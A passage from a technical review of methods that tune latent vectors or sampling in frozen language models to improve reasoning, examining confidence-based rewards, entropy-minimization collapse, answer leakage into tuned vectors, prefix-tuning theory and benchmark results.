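| Chance that at least one of eight samples is right | 94% | 34% |

The confidence scores improve, the greedy answer stays wrong, and the right answer becomes much harder to find by sampling.

Suppose a calibrated model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 and one other answer 0.3 on each of 100 questions, so the leading answer is right on 70 of them. One sample per question gets 70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3 = 58 right on average. If tuning raises the probability of every leading answer to 0.95, the average rises to 70 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.05 = 68. Greedy decoding gets 70 right both before and after tuning.

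Raising the probability can therefore improve sampled accuracy without correcting any case where the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. LTPO and DMLR decode greedily, so their accuracy improves only if tuning changes the answer. This is possible in a real model, because greedy decoding doesn't always find the answer the model would give most often. But the score doesn't favour changes towards the right answer over changes towards a wrong one.

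### Training models on their own confidence

Several teams have trained models to be more confident without using correct answers. Most of these experiments change the weights rather than keep them frozen, but they still test what happens when a model is optimized for confidence.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this kind for language models after pretraining. That study also included a version that changes no weights. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) reports that this version let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a demanding set of programming problems. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports that training to reduce entropy raised accuracy across model families, sizes and benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came from mathematics models that had scored near zero because they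 didn't follow instructions, so much of that improvement probably had little to do with reasoning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained for longer and found that the gains reversed. They compared self-certainty, negative entropy at each token, and the average token log-probability itself as rewards. Each update used 128 mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions per problem. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Some runs collapsed, and their responses suddenly became much shorter. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the early gains mainly to better instruction-following, with only a small improvement in reasoning.

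They also found little benefit for instruction-trained models, whereas *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports strong gains for such models. The disagreement matters because most tests of LTPO used instruction-trained models.

As the models became more confident, they used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", and Zhang and colleagues suggest this explains the later decline. Fu and colleagues had found that clusters of low-confidence words such as "wait" and "however" often come before errors, so ordinary answers without these clusters are more likely to be right. But a hard problem can cause both the low-confidence words and the error, and removing the words doesn't make the problem easier. It may also remove the step in which the model would have detected its mistake.

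A broader comparison by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with every reward based on the model's own outputs, including majority votes. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, as in the 100-question example. Training helps only when the model's initial confidence matches correctness. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's starting preferences than on the details of the method.

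Higher accuracy doesn't require lower entropy either. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training on verifiable answers with a penalty that kept entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than in a run without the penalty.

### What DMLR's analysis measures

Liu and colleagues justify DMLR's reward with an analysis of how confidence changes during written reasoning. For image $I$, question $q$ and known correct answer $Y$, they define the gain at step $t$ as

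$$G_t = \log p(Y \mid I, q, s_1, \ldots, s_t) - \log p(Y \mid I, q, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}),$$

where $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ are the reasoning steps so far. Across four benchmarks, reasoning that ended in a correct answer had a larger share of steps with positive gains.

This result is close to circular. The gains sum to the total change in the correct answer's log-probability, because the intermediate terms cancel. Reasoning that takes the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 has a total gain of 1.50, and reasoning that takes it from 0.2 to 0.05 has one of −1.39. A model that ends up giving the correct answer has usually raised that answer's probability along the way, so most of the difference follows from how the gain is defined.

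A second comparison avoids some of this circularity by including only reasoning chains that reached the correct answer. GPT-4o judged whether each chain was logically valid and factually consistent, and the chains it judged to be both had more steps with positive gains. This is better evidence that the measure reflects reasoning quality, but calculating the measure still requires the correct answer.

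DMLR has no correct answer at test time, so its reward is based on entropy at the vectors' positions. In the merchant example, the correct answer's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.05, which lowers its log-probability by 1.79. If the same two probabilities appeared at a vector's position, DMLR's reward would rise from 0.39 to 0.80. The reward can therefore rise while the correct answer becomes less likely, so evidence for one measure doesn't automatically support the other. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tests whether falling answer entropy goes with a rising probability of the true answer in sixteen models.

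DMLR's own runs provide more relevant evidence. Both the reward and accuracy rose with the number of iterations, but DMLR also adds image patches during those iterations, so the rise in confidence may not have caused the rise in accuracy.

#### The theorem

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem entitled "Confidence Reflects Reasoning Quality". It states that moving the vectors $h$ towards higher confidence $C$ improves reasoning quality $Q$ if and only if

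$$\nabla C(h) \cdot \nabla Q(h) > 0.$$

For a small step of size $\eta$ along the confidence gradient, the change in quality is approximately

$$Q(h + \eta \nabla C) - Q(h) \approx \eta\, \nabla C \cdot \nabla Q.$$

The theorem therefore shows only that raising confidence helps when the direction that increases confidence also increases quality. Whether this condition holds is the point in dispute, and Liu and colleagues don't show that it does. Researchers could check it on questions with known answers by using backpropagation to compare the gradient of the confidence score with the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability.

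Ye and colleagues derive the same condition for LTPO but present it as a limitation.

### LTPO's confident errors

Ye and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a MATH-500 problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. The correct answer is 2220. LTPO's search selected vectors that scored 6.375 and led the model to answer 120, which contains a 1. Vectors that led to the correct answer scored 4.781.

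They describe the wrong solution as fluent and assertive, and suggest that the search can overfit to the model's misplaced confidence. But LTPO calculates its score before the model writes anything, so the text's fluency can't have raised the score. The solution that reached 2220 is also faulty, because it gives 2220 as the smallest common multiple of 222 and 10, when 1110 is smaller.

Ye and colleagues also prove that if a set of vectors is a local peak of confidence but almost always leads to wrong answers, a search that starts close enough and keeps climbing will still end up there. The proof doesn't establish how common such peaks are. It also applies to smooth climbing over unlimited time, whereas LTPO takes at most 20 noisy steps.

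As mentioned earlier, LTPO does better when it keeps its highest-scoring vectors instead of its last ones, which suggests that the score is useful for choosing among candidates. This is weaker evidence that the updates help, because a search that reliably raised the score would find its best vectors at or near the end. Ye and colleagues also report that extra steps bring diminishing returns, which they think may be because the gap between confidence and correctness grows.

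### Possible remedies

**Taking few steps.** Stopping early makes sense if gains come first and damage later. According to He and colleagues, training on small datasets avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong, which is encouraging for tuning on a single question. But a step that changes weights isn't comparable to one that changes a few vectors, so 20 updates in one setting is a poor guide to the right number in the other. Without the correct answer, the program can't detect when accuracy on a question starts to fall, so developers have to choose the number of steps using other questions with known answers.

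**Staying near the starting point.** Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, penalise departures from the model's original behaviour. They choose among candidate reasoning paths $z$, each with an original probability $\pi_0(z)$ and a score $r(z)$. The best distribution under their penalty is

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the result closer to the original. They argue that without the penalty, the search would exploit the scorer's mistakes.

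The penalty limits how much tuning strengthens a wrong preference, but doesn't correct it. If the score is the model's own log-probability, the formula becomes $\pi \propto \pi_0^{\,1+1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.4$, a wrong answer with probability 0.7 rises to 0.95, as in the merchant example. With $\beta = 4$, it rises only to 0.74. No positive value of $\beta$ makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

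**Adding a fluency term.** A log-probability term like the one in ∇-Reasoner can prevent garbled output. It is less effective against repetition, which can have a high probability, and does nothing to prevent a well-written wrong answer such as 120. Adding the term makes no difference if the objective is already the model's own log-probability.

**Using an outside reward.** A checker trained on labelled answers can make the score reflect correctness. Du and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct. They tested it mainly on Huginn-3.5B, a model that reasons by repeatedly updating its hidden states, but also on ordinary language models. They kept the models' weights fixed and used the classifier to select among sampled reasoning paths instead of tuning vectors.

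| GSM8K accuracy (%) | No selection | Majority vote | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.8 | 52.9 | 56.5 |

For Huginn, a method based on the model's own confidence reached 34.2%, so the classifier gained more than three times as much. A classifier trained only on commonsense questions also improved Huginn's accuracy in mathematics. Huginn's hidden states therefore contain information about correctness that its confidence does not reflect, although Du and colleagues needed labelled answers to extract it.

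## What the gains show about latent capabilities

A latent capability is something the frozen weights can do under some input but don't do under ordinary prompts. Tuning the vectors leaves the weights unchanged, so a gain may come from a latent capability. It could also have other causes, each of which needs its own control: the vectors may contain the answer, the model may have had more attempts, or the untuned run may have had a poor prompt or too little room to write.

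| Explanation of a gain | Control that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The vectors reached an unused ability | Repeat the procedure on a model with random weights, which has no abilities. If the gain remains, it came from somewhere else. |
| The vectors smuggled in the answer | Tune towards a score that never uses the correct answer. |
| Extra attempts got lucky | Give ordinary sampling the same computation and the same way of choosing an answer. |
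| The baseline had a handicap | Give the untuned model the best available prompt, the same length limit and the same number of untuned placeholders. |

Several explanations can be true at once. In the text-only tests, random movement produced more than half of GradCuit's gain on three models, and a longer length limit helped Qwen3 14B far more than LTPO did.

The random-weights control matters most when the tuning uses labelled examples. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prefix trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights scored well above chance but barely above a rule that always picks the most common label, apparently because the prefix had learned from the training data which label was most common. Vectors tuned on a single unlabelled question have no labelled data to learn from.

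### Smuggling in the answer

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a tuned vector can carry. They placed one vector before a passage and tuned it by backpropagation to raise the log-probability of the passage's tokens, keeping the model frozen. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single vector let the model predict at least 99% of the tokens correctly in passages of up to 1,568 tokens.

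Fan fiction published after the model's release gave the same maximum as the passages from old books, which the model may have seen in training. The maximum for random sequences of words was 792 tokens. The vector removed almost the same total uncertainty from books as from random words (within about 7%), so the limit depended on how surprising the text was rather than its length. More vectors hold more text, and with 16 of them, a Llama model with 1 billion weights reproduced 7,168 tokens.

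A worked solution to a school mathematics problem might take 200 tokens, but the answer itself takes only one or two. If a program tunes even one vector to make the correct answer more probable, success may show only that the vector can encode that answer. For almost any short text, some input will make the model produce it, so under the definition above every correct answer would count as a latent capability. The definition is useful only if the program has to find the input without using the answer.

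LTPO, DMLR and GradCuit meet this condition, as does LatentSeek when the model grades itself. Chang and colleagues' gradient edits don't, because they raise the log-probability of the correct answer. LatentSeek's runs with the answer key also fail it, but less severely, because each grade shows only whether an attempt was right. Still, on a four-option question, ruling out three options identifies the answer.

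### What a prefix can change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked what vectors placed before the input can make a frozen model do. Their argument starts from a single attention layer. Let $u_{ij}$ measure how well position $i$ matches content token $j$, where the content is the question and the answer so far. Softmax turns these scores into the proportions in which position $i$ mixes in information:

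$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{u_{ir}}}.$$

A prefix vector $h$ adds one more term to the denominator. If it takes a share $b_i$ of the attention, every content token's share shrinks by the same factor:

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - b_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

Suppose a position gives three content tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its attention, and the prefix takes half. The shares fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first token still gets twice as much as the second. If $t_i$ is the layer's original output and $W_V$ a fixed weight matrix, the new output is

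$$t'_i = b_i\,W_V h + (1 - b_i)\,t_i.$$

The prefix therefore shifts the output in one direction, $W_V h$, and the content affects only the size of the shift. Longer prefixes allow more directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly use the extra ones.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, and its attention went to the smallest numbers first. No prefix they trained could make it sort in descending order, because it kept attending to the small numbers. Retraining the weights did work. They conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills from training, but can't teach a task that needs a new attention pattern.

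This is compatible with the smuggling results. Petrov and colleagues also constructed a transformer in which one vector can select any output sequence of a given length. The vector works as a lookup table that the model can read without a new attention pattern. In LLaMA-7B, using each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different completions, while varying a single vector gave at least 46,812.

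#### The assumptions

The equations compare attention with and without the prefix, assuming the content's hidden states are the same in both cases. This assumption holds exactly at the first layer. The prefix changes that layer's output, so later layers receive different hidden states and can attend differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly change attention patterns in language models, especially when the prefix is long. It disputes that fixed attention explains why prefix-tuning performs poorly.

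The theory also applies only to prefixes that don't depend on the question. A soft prompt placed before the question qualifies, because it can't attend to anything later. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that such a soft prompt is equivalent to a prefix, provided the content keeps the same position numbers. The vectors in LTPO, DMLR and GradCuit come after the question and take in information from it. Petrov and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover soft prompts in that position. Their result therefore restricts ordinary soft prompts much more than it does most latent thought vectors.

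In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion by treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over its training distribution and a prompt as evidence that it conditions on. In this framework, even the best prompt works only for some target tasks, and others require changing the weights.

### Four studies of unused ability

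*Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (Wang, Ma and Xu, 2026) tunes hidden states to make models write out their reasoning. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to supply vectors to a frozen model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changes only how the program samples text. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) works on problems that the model failed in all 32 attempts.

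| Study | What it raises | How | Uses the correct answer to the question being solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A trained classifier's score for step-by-step reasoning | Backpropagation through the classifier | No |
| Tire and colleagues | Agreement with written steps, then correct answers | Backpropagation, then a policy gradient, during training only | No |
| Karan and Du | The total log-probability of the text | Random rewriting, without a gradient or vectors | No |
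| Guo and colleagues | The log-probability of the correct answer, among other terms | Backpropagation | Yes |

None of the four evaluates the plain procedure of tuning vectors to raise the average token log-probability of the model's own output, and none applies all four controls.

### Making base models write out their steps

Base models have learned only to continue general text, and they often answer a question at once. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from Mistral 7B to problems from GSM8K's training set and had GPT-4 label which ones reasoned step by step. They trained small classifiers to recognise such reasoning from the hidden states. While the model answers, the program checks the hidden state $h_0$ before each token. If the classifier's output $f$ is below 0.5, up to 200 gradient steps raise

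$$\log f(h) - 0.01\,\lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2,$$

with some random noise. The second term keeps the new state close to the original.

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 11.3% to 18.2% with Mistral 7B and from 21.6% to 28.8% with Gemma 7B. Qwen1.5 4B, which already scored 49.3%, gained only 2 points. In one problem, a host invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest at $2 each. Mistral answered $12 without tuning, but with tuning it calculated that the host needs 12 bags, which cost $24.

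The baseline is at an obvious disadvantage because its prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer". The untuned model's replies averaged 16 tokens, compared with 68 after tuning. Wang and colleagues don't test a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning or gives worked examples. Du and colleagues recorded 36.8% for an untuned Mistral 7B model on the same benchmark, twice the tuned score here, although the model version and prompt may differ. Removing a single fixed direction from Mistral's hidden states, without tuning for each question, also gave 16.8%.

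The ability was clearly already in Mistral's weights, because the classifier's training examples came from the model's own samples. The program obtained them by trying the ten most likely first tokens and continuing greedily from each. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate repeated sampling would be. They list 0.04 seconds for ordinary generation and 0.33 for tuning, apparently per token. If every token needed tuning, one tuned answer would take as long as about eight ordinary answers of the same length, which would be enough for a majority vote. They acknowledge that the method can only unlock reasoning the model already has.

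### Vectors from a trained network

INTACT uses a network with 107 million weights. The network reads the frozen model's final hidden states and produces 16 vectors to place after the question. Training first adjusts the network until these vectors have much the same effect on the rest of a solution as the written steps they replace, then rewards correct answers. The mathematics version used 385,000 solved problems.

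On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 79.3% with Llama 3.2 3B, from 77.6% to 79.7% with Qwen2.5 3B and from 72.3% to 83.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Extra attempts can't explain these gains, because INTACT writes only one answer per question. With Llama 3.2 3B, it took 3.4 seconds, compared with 4.2 for the untuned model, so repeated sampling in the same time would not produce even one full answer. This comparison leaves out training time.

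The prompt explains much of the largest gain. Without the usual chat formatting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama kept writing after answering and used an average of 754 of the 768 tokens allowed. Chat formatting alone raised its score to 78.4%, which accounts for 6.1 points of the 11.3-point gain. Li and colleagues cite a score of 83.4% for this model with worked examples in its prompt, which is almost the same as INTACT's score.

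Tire and colleagues also trained one version on mathematics, science and code, and compared it with 16 trained vectors that stay the same for every question. The fixed vectors can improve formatting and style, but can't contain information about a particular question.

| Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vectors | 68.8 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
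| Same vectors for every question | 70.9 | 64.6 | 48.5 |
| INTACT | 71.1 | 73.6 | 61.6 |

The fixed vectors produce nearly all of the gain in mathematics, but less than half in science and less than a third in common sense, so vectors made for the individual question matter in those two subjects. The training data contained no commonsense questions, which makes it more likely that the frozen model supplied the knowledge. The network could still contribute to the gain itself, and a run with a random-weight model would help measure how much. Tire and colleagues checked that a program could read nearly all the untuned model's answers, but a better prompt might also have raised its science and commonsense scores.

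### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du's method, power sampling, draws whole texts $y$ with probability proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4.$$

If one text is twice as probable as another, it becomes 16 times as likely to come up.

A low sampling temperature applies the same power to each token separately, which can give a different result from power sampling. Suppose a model has three possible two-token answers: AB with probability 0.4, and BA and BB with 0.3 each. With a power of 4, a low temperature weights A as the first token by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so the answer starts with B 84% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the answer starts with A 61% of the time. Power sampling favours a first token that leads to one very probable text over a token that leads to several less probable ones.

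The program approximates this distribution by rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions' probabilities under the model, raised to the fourth power and corrected for how likely each rewrite was. It always accepts a version that this comparison favours and sometimes accepts one that it doesn't.
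4. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Sampling at the low temperature takes no more compute than ordinary sampling and gives between 63% and 77% of the improvement. Power sampling generates about 8.8 times as many tokens, so a fair comparison would allow ordinary sampling eight or nine answers. Karan and Du don't include a majority vote, but in the ∇-Reasoner experiments Qwen2.5 7B scored 69.8% on MATH-500 with a majority vote over eight answers, less than a point below power sampling. Prompts and length limits may differ between the two studies.

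These results show that a model's own likelihood contains useful information about which answers are right, but they don't show an ability that ordinary samples lack. When Karan and Du counted the problems solved at least once in many attempts, power sampling's advantage over ordinary sampling disappeared as the number of attempts grew. They also warn that maximising likelihood directly isn't necessarily best for reasoning. In their tests, an intermediate power of 4 gave the highest accuracy.

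Later studies disagree about how widely the method works. *Power-SMC* (2026) sampled from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the original method with Qwen3-4B-Base on harder problems. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as moderate-temperature sampling and slightly below greedy decoding's 11.1%. On AIME problems overall, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

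### Problems that 32 samples missed

LatentRevise looks for correct solutions that sampling has failed to find. Guo and colleagues sampled 32 answers from each model to each of about 14,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every time on 46.6% of the problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base on 25.8%. These problems are the best place to look for a latent capability, because 32 attempts with ordinary prompting have already failed to solve them.

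For each one, the program takes a failed answer and tunes the input embeddings $E$ of its first 80%. With $a$ for the correct answer, $c$ for the rest of the failed attempt and $r$ for the original opening, it raises

$$\log p(a \mid x, E) - \log p(c \mid x, E) + 0.1 \log p(r \mid x, E).$$

A stock phrase introduces the final answer $a$. After ten steps, the model writes a new ending. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller model reached the correct answer on about 40% of the problems it had always failed.

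Luck alone probably doesn't explain a figure that high. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem at least once in eight tries would succeed on about 6% of tries, and would fail 32 times in a row only 13% of the time. But Guo and colleagues don't report how many of these problems further ordinary samples would have solved with the same compute.

The greater concern is that the optimizer could write the correct answer into the vectors, because the objective contains that answer. Guo and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping every vector a weighted average of word embeddings. With their step sizes, the original token keeps about 66% of the weight at each position after ten steps. That limits the change, but the vocabulary includes the answer's digits, so the optimizer can still mix them in at any position in the solution.

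Indirect evidence suggests that the new solutions contain more than a copied answer. Many revisit an earlier step and correct it. Guo and colleagues also converted the tuned vectors back into ordinary tokens and trained the model on the successful solutions. Its average single-attempt accuracy on four other benchmarks rose from 16.1% to 17.6%, which would be surprising if the solutions only stated their answers. Reinforcement learning with these solutions took 7.2 hours, compared with 9.6 for standard reinforcement learning with 16 samples per problem. The resulting model solved an average of 53.5% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 50.7% for the standard method and 46.7% before any training.

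That 53.5% fell to 26.1% when the vectors were not restricted to averages of word embeddings, as one would expect if unrestricted vectors had encoded the answers and the reasoning had been poor. It fell to 39.6% when the objective left out the correct answer. Both results were below the untrained model's. The version without the correct answer in the objective is the closest to what a program could do on a new question, although it still used the answer key to decide which solutions to keep.
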